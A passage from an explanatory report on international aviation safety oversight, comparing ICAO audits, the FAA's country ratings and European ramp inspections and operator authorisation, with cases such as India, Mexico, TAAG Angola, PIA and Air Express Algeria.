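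The concern is about the country's aviation authority, and ICAO's *USOAP Results* cautions that it does not necessarily mean that any particular airline, aircraft or airport is deficient. ICAO sends the details to all member states so that each can decide what to do, and the audited state commits to reporting its progress regularly.

The number of open concerns in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025, according to the African Civil Aviation Commission's presentation *Abuja Safety Targets Gaps and Implementation Status* (2026). The three relate to the design and validation of flight procedures, the published paths that pilots follow when flying on instruments. They matter to all airlines that fly in those countries, including foreign ones, because their crews rely on the procedures, but they give little reason to distrust the countries' own airlines.

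### The latest scores

In July 2026 ICAO put the world average for 2025 at 69 per cent, while the trade publication Aviacionaldia reported 69.8 per cent. The average was 62.5 per cent in 2014 and 68.7 per cent at the end of 2024. The three weakest elements in 2025 were again the resolution of safety issues, qualified staff and surveillance.

The most recent regional figures are for the end of 2024. The last column shows the change since 2014 in percentage points.

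| ICAO region | Legislation | Qualified staff | Surveillance | Resolution of safety issues | Change in resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 67.3 | 76.8 | 70.5 | +1.2 |
| South America | 78.3 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 | −1.2 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 60.9 | +7.0 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 57.1 | +1.3 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 74.5 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | −7.4 |
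| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 37.6 | +13.7 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 61.0 | 48.5 | 35.7 | +7.2 |

Africa's two regions started with the lowest scores on resolving safety issues and have improved the most. Nearly every region is short of qualified staff. Staffing is the weakest element even in Europe, which scores only six points higher on it than Western and Central Africa. The much larger gaps in surveillance and enforcement must have other causes as well, such as too little money for inspections or too little political support for penalizing airlines.

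Some figures for single subjects are more alarming than the averages. Nearly 30 per cent of states lack detailed procedures to ensure that an airline has implemented all the rules before it receives an air operator certificate (AOC). About 45 per cent have no complete programme for checking certificate holders afterwards, and around 40 per cent have no procedures for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline leaves faults uncorrected.

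Declaring differences from ICAO's standards is another weak point. About 80 per cent of states have difficulty identifying the significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook for airspace users. The audit question on this has the lowest score worldwide of all the priority questions.

### Targets for 2026 to 2028

Until 2025, ICAO's global plan gave states a deadline for reaching a certain overall score. The draft that ICAO put to its Assembly that year dropped this approach as ineffective. States with low scores knew they couldn't reach the target in time, which discouraged them from acting at all.

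The plan replaces it with three narrower targets for 2028. All states should commit to funding their authorities properly, and at least 70 per cent should have enough money, as measured by question 2.051. All should improve their scores for having qualified accident investigators and airport inspectors, and for resolving safety problems at airports. No state should end up below the 2025 world average on any of these scores.

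The funding target is modest, since 67.57 per cent of states already passed the question and four or five more would be enough to meet it. The other two targets are much harder. They require the weakest authorities to reach today's average within three years, and could discourage them just as the old target did. ICAO chose these subjects because they had some of the lowest scores. But none of the three targets deals directly with the inspectors who supervise airlines, and those inspectors matter most to an official deciding whether to admit an airline.

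Some governments still prefer an overall score. Bernama's *Malaysia Targets 90 Pct ICAO Effective Implementation Score By 2028* reports that Malaysia's national plan, launched in September 2026, aims for a score of at least 90 per cent.

### How far to trust a score

A score can be many years old. ICAO made 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that rate it would need 16 years to audit all 193 members once. By the end of 2024, it had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. Another 28 states had received no audit or validation since the move to continuous monitoring. The world average for 2024 covers only the remaining 159.

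Authorities can change a lot between audits. Among states that ICAO had audited more than once under the new system, the latest score was higher in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and lower in 39, by 15 points. ICAO takes the overall gain of five points as a sign that audits improve oversight. But a new audit typically moved a state's score by about 18 points, up or down, so an old score may be well out of date.

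ICAO admits that demand for its audits exceeds its staff's capacity. At the end of 2024 it had 114 auditors on its roster, only 18 of whom were qualified in aircraft operations. It depends on national authorities to lend it experts. Choosing which states to audit by risk makes better use of these people, but a state with no obvious problems may wait a very long time for an audit.

Between visits, "continuous monitoring" depends heavily on what states report about themselves. ICAO's *How to Conduct PQ Self-Assessment and Submit/Update Corrective Action Plans (CAPs)* (2024) explains how states answer the protocol questions online. ICAO does not validate the answers, so they can't raise a state's score, but it uses them to decide which states to audit and how to prepare. A flattering self-assessment might therefore help a declining authority avoid an early visit.

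Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to deal with. ICAO found that authorities supervising air navigation often write technical guidance that mirrors the protocol questions without explaining what inspectors should verify or how. Such guidance may satisfy an auditor without changing how inspections are done. Remote reviews add to the problem because they let a state raise its score by improving its paperwork.

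ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts* addressed part of this by calling for a focused and balanced set of questions and less administrative work for states. ICAO also tried grading the maturity of a state's programme for safety management, the systematic search for risks before they cause accidents. After seven of these assessments, it returned to "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory" for consistency, but wrote the new questions to test how the programme performs in practice. This seems a sensible compromise, although ICAO still had to test the new method when it reported on it.

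ICAO also limits what it publishes. Its website shows the public only each state's average score in each technical area. For the invented country above, a passenger could see the scores for operations and airworthiness, but not the 25 per cent for qualified staff. Governments can read the full reports and individual findings through a restricted system, under a code of conduct that allows them to use the information only to improve aviation safety. The official in London can therefore see which questions Costa Rica failed.

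ICAO has also tried to pool information with other organisations that audit states. At two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, participants found legal and technical obstacles to a common system and settled for separate exchanges. ICAO now shares its schedule and coordinates visits with partners including the United States, EASA and the European Commission, but these partners still make their own assessments, so a weak authority may have to answer similar questions from several of them.

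## Rating countries: the FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment

The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities seven years before ICAO began its audits in 1999. The FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) now covers the same eight critical elements as ICAO's audits, but it ends in a public pass or fail with commercial consequences. Category 1 means a country's authority meets ICAO standards. Category 2 means it doesn't, and the country's airlines can't expand their services to the United States.

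Foreign governments have a strong reason to let the FAA's inspectors in, because turning them away would put their airlines' access to the American market at risk. The FAA bases the programme partly on Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, which lets the United States refuse scheduled services. It also relies on the safety clause in the model American air transport agreement, which provides for consultations, much like the British–Costa Rican one.

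### From a crash on Long Island to a public list

On 25 January 1990 Avianca flight 52, a Colombian airliner, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York. The crash raised questions about how the FAA supervised foreign airlines, and that December the newspaper *Newsday* ran a five-part series on some of these airlines' poor safety records. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the agency then tested a new method by visiting 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. It formally established the assessment programme in August 1992.

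By September 1994, when the FAA decided to publish its ratings, it had found that two-thirds of the authorities it had assessed were deficient. At first it used three categories, with Category 2 for "conditional" authorities and Category 3 for "unacceptable" ones. In May 2000 it merged Category 3 into Category 2, so the public could no longer tell conditional authorities from unacceptable ones.

Another problem was outdated ratings. Some countries stayed on the list for years after their airlines had stopped flying to the United States, although the FAA no longer had much contact with their authorities. Under the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), a country is removed from the list if, for four years, none of its airlines has flown to the United States or shared codes with an American airline, and its authority has had no significant dealings with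 the FAA.

In September 2022 the FAA shortened the period to two years. It argued in its Federal Register policy statement (2022) that an old Category 1 rating could give travellers "a false sense of safety", while an old Category 2 rating could seem to penalise a country unfairly. The FAA suspended the whole policy in August 2024, after receiving unspecified "inquiries and questions", and the 2013 rules remained in force. On the same day it proposed the two-year limit again, this time inviting public comment.

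In May 2024, Congress gave the programme its own section in Title 49 (Transportation) of the U.S. Code. The law requires the FAA to remove inactive countries but lets it decide how long a country must be inactive before removal.

The 2022 policy statement also offered "broad evidence" that the programme works, since 90 per cent of rated countries were by then in Category 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the countries on the list in 2022 were not the same ones the FAA had assessed by 1994. The removal rule can also raise the percentage without any authority having improved, because a Category 2 country with no flights to the United States can't start any with its own aircraft, so it is likely to become inactive and drop off the list.

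### An assessment from start to finish

A country's first assessment starts when one of its airlines asks the US Department of Transportation for permission to fly to the United States with its own aircraft and crews, or to carry an American airline's code on its flights. The department then asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority is competent. In 2022 the FAA noted that many requests for an assessment came from countries that had no airline ready to fly to the United States, and clarified that it would wait for an airline to apply before assessing a country.

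The FAA can reassess a country at any time. The law requires assessments "on a regular basis" but sets no interval. According to the Federal Register statement, the FAA runs a risk analysis at least once a year to find the Category 1 countries that most need another look. The warning signs include a long time since the last assessment, unresolved ICAO findings, bad ramp inspections, complaints, and airlines that wet-lease their aircraft to other countries. The analysis also counts new American routes and inquiries from Congress, so it measures both American interest in a country and the quality of its oversight.

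Before the visit, the FAA asks the authority to fill in an optional checklist. The questions come from three annexes to the Chicago Convention, on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. The FAA leaves out airports, air traffic control and security, so its assessment is narrower than ICAO's and closer to what an official needs to know about a foreign airline.

The visit usually takes a week. The team has a leader and at least one expert each in operations, maintenance and aviation law. They go through the checklist with local officials, look at a sample of records, and investigate further where they find a weakness. They usually visit an airline or two, but only to see how the authority deals with them. The FAA can use other reliable information to supplement or replace a visit.

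If the team finds that the authority falls short, the FAA must notify the country and, within 90 days, request and begin "final discussions". In these discussions, the FAA recommends corrections and checks what the authority has already done. It then decides whether the authority has corrected the problems. This gives a country some time to repair its oversight before it is rated, so it can receive a Category 1 rating even if the inspectors initially found problems.

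A country must meet the standards for all eight elements to get Category 1. If it fails even one, the FAA puts it in Category 2. The FAA would almost certainly put the invented country from the previous section in Category 2, despite its ICAO score of 80 per cent, because the FAA's system doesn't let good laws make up for untrained inspectors.

When a country fails, the FAA publishes the country's name on the FAA website and in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and briefs two congressional committees. A Category 2 country can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready. It can also sign a technical assistance agreement, under which the FAA helps it plan and make corrections.

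### What a Category 2 rating stops

The effects depend on whether the country's airlines already flew to the United States when the FAA assessed it. The table is based on the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* and, for codeshares, on how the agency treated Mexico in 2021.

| Service | Effect of Category 2 |
|---|---|
| Existing flights to the United States | They continue at current levels, under closer FAA surveillance |
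| New routes, extra flights or other changes | Not allowed |
| First flights by a country with no existing service | Not allowed |
| Flights with aircraft wet-leased from a US airline or an approved airline from a Category 1 country | Allowed, including new services |
| A US airline's code on the country's flights | Not allowed |
| Domestic flights and flights to third countries | No effect, unless they carry a US airline's code |

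The wet-lease exception makes sense because a different authority supervises those flights.

Codeshares have been treated less consistently. The FAA says a 1995 policy limits them, like flights, to their level at the time of the assessment. But when the FAA downgraded Mexico, American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own codes on all Mexican-operated flights. A foreign airline can therefore lose some of its existing passengers after a downgrade, as well as the chance to grow as planned.

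### India: clearance from ICAO, then a downgrade

India had been in Category 1 since 1997. In December 2012, ICAO audited the country's aviation authority, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), and raised two significant safety concerns, one about operations and one about airworthiness, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). ICAO confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved both. But the concerns had also alarmed the FAA, which audited the DGCA in September, followed up in December and downgraded India in January 2014.

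The FAA failed India's aviation authority five months after ICAO had cleared it. This was possible because an authority can remove the immediate danger behind a significant safety concern while still falling short elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* reports that, according to Indian government records, the main finding behind the downgrade was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, who check how airlines fly their aircraft. Staff numbers count for very little in ICAO's score, but the FAA considered the shortage serious enough to fail India.

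India regained Category 1 in April 2015, after 15 months. The FAA returned in October 2021 and, after consultations and two more reviews, announced in April 2023 that India would keep its rating.

The FAA most recently audited India from 16 to 20 November 2026, a year after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad and killed 260 people. It briefed senior DGCA officials when it finished, but the result is at least a few months away, and India stays in Category 1 until then. A downgrade would hurt Air India most, because it is the only Indian airline with direct flights to the United States.

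The DGCA knew the dates well in advance. By early October it had carried out two rounds of inspections, mainly at Air India and IndiGo, and officials said inspectors had made serious observations for the airlines to correct. It planned a final round covering every airline before the Americans arrived.

This preparation is evidence that the prospect of an assessment makes an authority work harder, which is presumably good for safety. It also means the FAA saw the DGCA at its busiest. The FAA team can't easily tell from a week of looking at records whether the inspections will continue at that pace, although older files should give it some idea of what the DGCA does in a normal year.

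### Mexico: 28 months in Category 2

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), between October 2020 and February 2021, and downgraded the country to Category 2 that May. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) mentions "several areas of non-compliance" but does not name them, and gives only the general definition of Category 2. Officials in other countries could not tell from it whether the fault lay in Mexico's laws, staff or inspections.

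Existing flights continued, but the airlines could not open new routes to the United States or, according to the Mexican newspaper La Razón, add aircraft to their existing American permits. Mexico took almost twice as long as India to regain Category 1, which the FAA restored in September 2023. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes more than two years of joint work, during which the agency sent experts to Mexico several times under technical assistance agreements.

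Less than three years later Mexico was preparing for another assessment. In 2026 the FAA reviewed 339 items and made 21 observations, which AFAC described as technical, operational and administrative. They concern out-of-date rules, circulars and manuals, as well as inspection programmes, training and staffing. The FAA is due to check the corrections in December and give its final result in February 2027.

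If every observation counted as a failed question, Mexico would have passed about 94 per cent of the items, an excellent score under ICAO's formula. Under the FAA's rules it could still fail if the faults left any of the eight elements below the standard. AFAC can rewrite a manual in a few weeks, but it will need much longer to recruit and train inspectors, so the observations about staff are probably the most worrying.

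### Nigeria and the countries missing from the list

Nigeria is in neither Category 1 nor Category 2. It first reached Category 1 in August 2010 and kept the rating after assessments in 2014 and 2017. In September 2022 the FAA removed it from the list because no Nigerian airline had flown a Nigerian-registered aircraft to the United States in the previous two years.

Some press reports later presented this as an American ban on Nigerian airlines. Nigeria's civil aviation authority, the NCAA, responded that the removal had "absolutely nothing to do" with any deficiency in its oversight. It pointed out that ICAO's audits had found no significant safety concerns, and that a Nigerian airline could still serve the United States with an aircraft wet-leased from a Category 1 country.

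The NCAA has an obvious interest in this account, but the account matches the rule that the FAA had just introduced. Suspending that rule in 2024 did not return Nigeria to the list, because a country that has left the list needs a full reassessment before the FAA can rate it again.

The FAA has no current opinion on a country that isn't on the list, and airlines from that country can't start flying to the United States with their own aircraft. The same restriction applies to newcomers from Category 2 countries. Air Peace has run into this problem with its plans for direct flights to New York. Nigeria's NCAA reports in *Nigeria Ready for FAA Category 1 Reassessment* (2026) that it declared itself ready at a meeting with the FAA in July 2026 and also asked for technical assistance in specialised areas, which suggests that it still expects some difficulties.

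The FAA list of 18 April 2025 has 84 entries, 80 of them in Category 1. The four in Category 2 are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean authority, which supervises aviation for six small states. Countries join the list when their airlines become interested in the American market. Bahrain joined in November 2024 with a Category 1 rating. India and Mexico were still in Category 1 in late 2026, with their latest assessments unfinished.

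Only seven African countries appear, all in Category 1: Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Africa has the highest accident rate of any region, but the list shows no failing authorities there because the weakest ones mostly supervise airlines that don't fly to the United States. A British official should also be a little careful with the ratings of countries that are listed. According to Aviation Week (2024), the FAA's auditors concentrate on how the authority handles the airlines whose flights prompted the review, and not necessarily on how effective it is overall. The rating could therefore miss an authority that supervises its one transatlantic airline closely but neglects the others.

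### One grade, and long gaps between visits

Because the FAA uses a single pass mark, an authority that fails one of the eight elements gets the same rating as one that fails all eight. A country that reduces its failures from eight to one gets little public credit, since its published rating stays the same.

There is still a reasonable case for a pass-or-fail rating. Recognition under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention is also a yes-or-no test, and the official in London must either admit the airline or refuse it. The FAA could keep the pass mark and also publish the result for each element, which would help other governments without changing what any airline may do.

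The long gaps between visits are harder to defend. The FAA rated Costa Rica Category 1 in 1996 and returned to reassess it in October 2018, 22 years later. According to the FAA, Malaysia received its Category 1 rating in 2003 and was reassessed in April 2019. Both countries failed their reassessments. These dates don't show when their oversight fell below the standard, but travellers may have relied on a wrong rating for years. Both countries had returned to Category 1 by April 2025.

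The FAA defends the gaps between assessments by saying that it stays in touch with foreign authorities. Foreign airlines that fly their own aircraft to the United States need FAA permissions called operations specifications, and supervising these requires regular contact with the home authority. The FAA also audits codeshare arrangements. In its view, such contact keeps a rating current, and a rating becomes unreliable after two years without it. The Costa Rican and Malaysian cases suggest that contact is a poor substitute for a visit, or at least that the FAA was slow to act on what it learned. India's last two audits were only five years apart, so the gaps may be getting shorter, at least for countries with recent trouble.

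### Pressure on the FAA and the timing of the freeze

A downgrade embarrasses a foreign government and can hurt American airlines with partners in that country, so the FAA is likely to face requests to wait. By law, the FAA must consult the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Transportation when it assesses a country, and again before it tells the country that it has not corrected its faults, but the head of the FAA makes the decision.

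The agency came close to admitting the problem in 2022, when it said that a new policy would give it "freedom from external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities". Previously, a country's airlines could keep adding American routes until the reassessment was over. Under the new policy, the FAA would freeze flights and codeshares at their current level as soon as it told the country that it had safety concerns and planned a reassessment. It would also stop accepting certain approvals that the country's aviation authority issued under safety agreements with the United States. With these restrictions already in place, foreign officials would gain nothing by delaying the reassessment.

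An early freeze would harm countries that turn out to be compliant. India's 2021 audit took 18 months to produce a result, and India passed. A freeze would have kept Air India from expanding in the United States for all of that time because of a suspicion that the FAA didn't confirm. But without a freeze, airlines from a noncompliant country can expand while the FAA deliberates, as Mexican airlines could for several months before May 2021.

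The FAA left the early freeze out of its 2024 proposal. It suggested adding an asterisk to a country's Category 1 rating during a reassessment, to let travellers know about it. This would be more open than the present system, but it would restrict nobody, and some travellers would surely read the asterisk as a verdict. As Aviation Week noted, the FAA didn't describe the objections that had led it to drop the earlier rule, so outsiders can't tell whether those objections were about safety, fairness or money.

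The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, announced a review of the programme in January 2024, saying it was uncertain how the recent changes affected the FAA's ability to verify that foreign authorities still complied with ICAO standards. The review was still in progress when the FAA withdrew those changes in August.

None of these reforms would have dealt with an odd feature of Category 2, which is that airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States even though the FAA has found that their authority doesn't supervise them properly. A Category 2 country without existing service can't start flights with its own aircraft, even if its authority is no worse. This difference depends on which airlines started service first and has little to do with risk.

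The law doesn't require this leniency. Once a country has failed to correct its faults, the FAA may impose conditions on or revoke its airlines' permission to fly to the United States, and it can act immediately against a safety threat at any stage. The best argument for restraint is that stopping every flight would punish good airlines and their passengers for a government office's failings. But if the home authority can't vouch for an airline, someone else has to, and under Category 2 that job falls to FAA inspectors who mostly see the aircraft after it has landed.

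## Inspecting foreign aircraft and authorising their operators

The FAA's ratings apply to whole countries, so they treat a country's best and worst airlines alike. European authorities also check individual airlines directly. Inspectors examine foreign aircraft parked at European airports, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether an airline from outside the EU may fly there commercially. The Costa Rican airline would face both checks if it flew its leased aircraft to Madrid instead of London, since Britain is no longer an EASA member.

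### How the ramp inspections began

On 6 February 1996 a Boeing 757 of the Turkish charter airline Birgenair crashed off the Dominican Republic, killing all 189 people on board, most of them German tourists. The safety of foreign charter airlines became a political issue in Europe. That year the European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of European governments, launched the Safety Assessment of Foreign Aircraft (SAFA) programme.

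States took part in ramp inspections voluntarily until a 2004 directive obliged EU members to inspect aircraft from outside the EU. According to EASA's *Ramp Inspection Manual* (2022), a single programme now covers foreign and EU airlines. Inspectors in EASA's member states judge EU airlines by EU rules and all others by ICAO's standards.

EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026) records 10,683 inspections in 2025 by 48 states, some outside Europe. Inspectors examined 6,804 aircraft belonging to 1,229 operators. About half of the inspections were SAFA checks of international commercial aeroplanes.

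### What inspectors do between two flights

When the aircraft from San José parks in Madrid, two inspectors usually meet it. One waits at the door while the other walks around the outside, which should take 10 to 15 minutes on a narrow-body aircraft if nothing is wrong. In the cockpit, the inspectors look at the pilots' licences, the manuals, the fuel and weight calculations, and the technical log, in which crews and mechanics record defects. They also check the cabin's safety equipment and whether the cargo is properly tied down.

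The checklist has just over 50 items, and inspectors cover as many as time allows. In 2025 they covered 44 on average. They are supposed to finish within the planned stop unless they find a problem. If the aircraft arrives late and has to leave soon, EASA advises them to focus on the items that matter most for safety. They may not open access panels, except to trace a leak with the crew's help. If a crew refuses an inspection without a valid reason, the authority should consider keeping the aircraft on the ground, where national law allows it.

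Inspectors grade each fault, or "finding", by its effect on safety, which the trade site AviationHunt summarises as minor, significant or major.

| Category | Effect on safety | Example | What follows | Findings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | A loose fastener on a secondary part of the structure | The inspectors inform the crew or the operator | 4,754 |
| 2 | Significant | A known defect that nobody reported or assessed | The airline and its home authority are notified, and the airline must provide evidence of a correction | 3,048 |
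| 3 | Major | Cargo not secured in all directions | As for category 2, plus action before the aircraft leaves | 2,042 |

For a category 3 finding, the inspecting authority can restrict the flight, require a correction before departure, ground the aircraft or impose an immediate operating ban. If a cabin attendant fails an alcohol test, for example, the airline must take that person off duty. It may then have to find a replacement or carry fewer passengers so that the remaining crew is large enough.

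Many category 3 findings are less alarming than the word "major" suggests. In 2025 they included 161 cases of improperly secured cabin equipment and 103 of service carts with faulty brakes. A crew can often deal with such faults in minutes, although a loose cart could badly injure someone in turbulence.

Inspectors rarely found missing or invalid certificates. They recorded only 28 findings about certificates of airworthiness, but 1,218 about how airlines reported and repaired defects. In 604 of those, they found no evidence that the airline had identified or was monitoring a significant defect. These findings are probably the most useful to an official, because they concern whether the airline notices its own faults.

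At a meeting with regulators in October 2025, airlines made the reasonable complaint that inspectors sometimes record a defect before the crew has finished its own pre-flight check. EASA's *Minutes of Meeting Ramp Inspection Forum (RIF) 2025* (2025) call this "a delicate issue". An inspector who waits learns whether the crew would have caught the fault, but an early warning gives the airline more time to fix it and may prevent a delay.

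### Choosing the next aircraft

All participating states enter their reports in a shared EASA database, so an inspector in Madrid can see what colleagues in Paris found last month and check whether the airline has fixed it. Authorities can also enter information from whistle-blowers, air traffic controllers and maintenance companies. EASA always grants access to an airline's home authority if it asks, and the authority then receives notice of each inspection with category 2 or 3 findings. The Costa Rican authority, for example, could learn about faults that its own inspectors had missed.

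EASA sets inspection targets for the busier airlines, partly to stop several countries from inspecting the same airline too often. It starts with a measure of traffic:

Traffic exposure = landings in all EASA member states ÷ number of those states with more than 50 landings

Suppose the Costa Rican airline made 600 landings in Spain last year, 270 in France and 30 in Italy. Its traffic exposure is 900 ÷ 2 = 450. The airline qualifies for an individual target because its exposure is above 250 and it has more than 50 landings in at least two states. EASA then sets a total number of inspections based on the traffic figure and its confidence in the airline and the home authority, and divides that total among the member states. The targets are confidential.

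When EASA tried this method in 2018, the inspection targets for the most frequently inspected airlines fell sharply. One airline had 154 inspections in 2017 and a target of 67 the next year, according to EASA's *SAFA inspections*. That freed inspectors for other airlines. For smaller operators, each country receives only a combined target and chooses which aircraft to inspect.

States outside this target system can use a simpler formula:

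Minimum inspections a year = operators with at least 50 landings + 0.2 × operators with fewer + total landings ÷ 2,000

A country with 40 regular foreign operators, 60 occasional ones and 50,000 landings by their aircraft would need 40 + 12 + 25 = 77 inspections. That is about one for every 650 landings.

Inspectors can depart from their plans for a good reason. EASA keeps a priority list that includes newly authorised airlines, airlines suspected of illegal commercial flights, and all airlines from countries with weak oversight. The European Commission can also ask for more checks on a country's airlines. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025), it asked member states to prioritise inspections of Iraqi airlines, only two of which it had banned.

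### Why a high ratio does not prove that an airline is unsafe

The simplest way to summarise the results is to divide the number of findings by the number of inspections. For the whole programme in 2025, this gives 9,844 ÷ 10,683 = 0.92. (Another table in the same EASA report adds up to 10,099 findings.)

Suppose inspectors checked an airline ten times and recorded six findings in category 1, three in category 2 and one in category 3. That is 1.0 findings per inspection, slightly worse than the programme average. If an official ignores the minor (category 1) findings, the airline has 0.4 per inspection, slightly better than the average of 0.48. Another airline with ten category 3 findings in ten inspections would also score 1.0 on the first measure, despite being in a far worse state.

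A single inspection can also sharply raise the ratio of an airline that has had few inspections. If one inspection produces four findings and another produces none, the ratio is 2.0, more than twice the average. In EASA's *Slido Q&A RIF 2025*, a participant complained that single findings have a large effect on small fleets, and EASA replied that a task force was reviewing the method.

EASA also uses a "SAFA ratio" for individual airlines. It told the 2025 forum that the ratio is "not a safety indicator" but a reason to look more closely, and warned against comparing operators directly. This caution is justified because inspectors target suspicious aircraft rather than a random sample of flights. Airlines also complained that authorities apply the categories inconsistently. Findings can also increase because inspectors have become stricter, even if no aircraft has got worse. EASA suspected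 that its revised guidance of 2022 had contributed to a recent rise.

Regional comparisons have the same weakness. In 2010, when the programme averaged 0.94 findings per inspection, FlightGlobal reported 1.53 for airlines from Latin America and the Caribbean and 1.44 for African airlines. In IATA's figures for 2021–25, African airlines had more than four times the accident rate of Latin American ones. The years differ, but findings per inspection were clearly a poor guide to which region's airlines would later have the higher accident rate.

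An airline that disputes a finding must raise it with the country that made it, because EASA can't overrule national inspectors. National law commonly allows appeals against a grounding but not against the finding behind it. At the forum, airlines asked for someone other than the original inspector to handle disputes, which would make the ratio fairer and more reliable.

### What an inspection cannot see

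An inspection can reveal a worn tyre, but not whether the pilots have practised an engine failure in a simulator. The inspectors don't visit the airline's maintenance base or examine its training records, and they can't tell from one crew whether the airline's other crews are flying exhausted. They may find that a defect went unrecorded without learning whether the mechanic was careless or a manager had discouraged him from recording it.

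An inspector also wouldn't notice that a pilot had cheated in the exams, because the licence itself would be genuine.

### How an airline gets EU authorisation

Third-country operator (TCO) authorisation is meant to fill some of these gaps. Under Regulation 452/2014, a non-EU airline needs this authorisation for commercial flights to the EU. One authorisation covers all of EASA's member states, but only for safety, so the Costa Rican airline would still need Spain's permission to carry passengers on the route.

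The airline applies to EASA with its AOC and information about its aircraft and organisation. EASA starts with a desk review, which is more or less detailed depending on the risk. It may approve an airline on the documents alone if it has enough confidence in the airline and the authority that oversees it. Otherwise it asks for more evidence and may audit the airline on site. If EASA finds faults, the airline must propose corrections that deal with their causes. EASA (2026) amended the detailed procedure in July 2026.

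EASA continues to monitor airlines after authorising them. It placed TAAG Angola Airlines under closer monitoring in November 2024 because of serious unresolved problems in its operations, maintenance and safety management. An audit in April 2025 found 16 breaches. According to the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, EASA told TAAG on 30 April that it intended to suspend the authorisation, and gave the airline two weeks to reduce the immediate risks and propose corrections. EASA accepted TAAG's plan and ended the suspension process in June.

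When EASA's auditors returned in April 2026, they could close one major problem but found 12 new breaches, so the closer monitoring continued. TAAG had kept its authorisation because of an accepted plan, but the plan was poor evidence that the airline had learned to find its own faults. Immediate suspension would have been safer for passengers if the remaining faults were dangerous, but it would have punished an airline that was at least cooperating.

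### Pakistan International Airlines: four years without authorisation

EASA suspended the authorisation of Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) from 1 July 2020, initially for six months. In May, one of PIA's Airbus A320s had crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. A month later, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had dubious licences and that other people had sat exams for them. EASA doubted both the airline's safety management and the Pakistani authority's ability to certify and supervise airlines.

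EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024, and PIA resumed flights to Paris in January 2025. Although the suspension formally applied to a single airline, it had some of the same drawbacks as an FAA downgrade, because an airline can retrain its pilots and reorganise its management but can't repair the state's licensing system.

### Air Express Algeria: refused, then banned

Air Express Algeria mainly serves the oil and gas industry from Hassi Messaoud, in Algeria's main oil-producing region. Its fleet consists of Beechcraft 1900D and LET L-410 turboprops and Citation business jets, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026).

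The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Polish text of the regulation that banned the airline, describes how EASA handled the airline's application for TCO authorisation, submitted on 2 June 2025. EASA found no verifiable evidence that the airline ran a training programme for its pilots. Another eight problems remained open because the airline had not properly analysed their causes. On 19 December EASA refused the application on safety grounds.

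The Commission then invited the airline and Algeria's aviation authority to a hearing on 19 May 2026. The airline accepted all of EASA's findings. But despite repeated questions, it could not adequately explain why it had no training programme or training records, or show how it would retrain all its pilots in time. It had therefore not shown that every pilot flying for it was fully qualified.

The authority said that it had found some of the same faults in 2025, but did not say which ones or what it had done about them. It reported an increase in inspections but did not show that they had improved. It also claimed that the airline had corrected everything except for setting up a compliance department, due in September 2026. The airline then told the same hearing that its corrections would not be complete until the end of the year. The Commission concluded that this contradiction damaged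 the authority's credibility, since an authority should know how much progress an airline under special supervision has made.

In its February 2025 audit, ICAO had already found serious failings in certification, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. By the time of the hearing, Algeria had carried out only 12 per cent of its corrective plans for operations, licensing and airworthiness.

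In June 2026 the Commission put Air Express Algeria on the EU Air Safety List. The airline had already been refused permission for commercial flights to the EU, so the ban mainly added a public warning. The Commission left other Algerian airlines off the list but asked member states to prioritise inspecting their aircraft.

The case shows why it helps to ask an airline for evidence, since a ramp inspector would have been unlikely to discover that the training programme was missing. But EASA examined Air Express Algeria because the airline had applied, and an equally bad airline that never applies could avoid this scrutiny. A public ban after a failed application may encourage some airlines to fix their problems before applying, but it may also deter others from applying.

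### Alerts for banned and unauthorised flights

An airline without permission might try to fly anyway. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, therefore uses information from EASA's ramp inspection team to check flight plans for banned airlines, airlines without TCO authorisation and airlines on EASA's priority list. Its system raises an alarm when one of them files a flight plan, and national authorities decide how to respond. An alert about an airline without authorisation is one reason inspectors may abandon their planned work to meet the aircraft.

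The system depends on flight plans that correctly state the operator and purpose of each flight. Airport information is even less reliable than flight plans, because codeshares and wet leases can hide the actual operator, so EASA tells inspectors to check it against the flight plan.

Air Express Algeria got around the rules more simply, intentionally or not, by flying medical evacuations to the EU as general aviation, a category for private and other non-commercial flights. The Commission considered them commercial flights that needed TCO authorisation. An automated search for unauthorised commercial flights could easily miss flights that operators don't declare as commercial. Inspectors are more likely to catch them, since they may ask passengers how they booked and whether they have tickets.

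### The American approval of individual airlines

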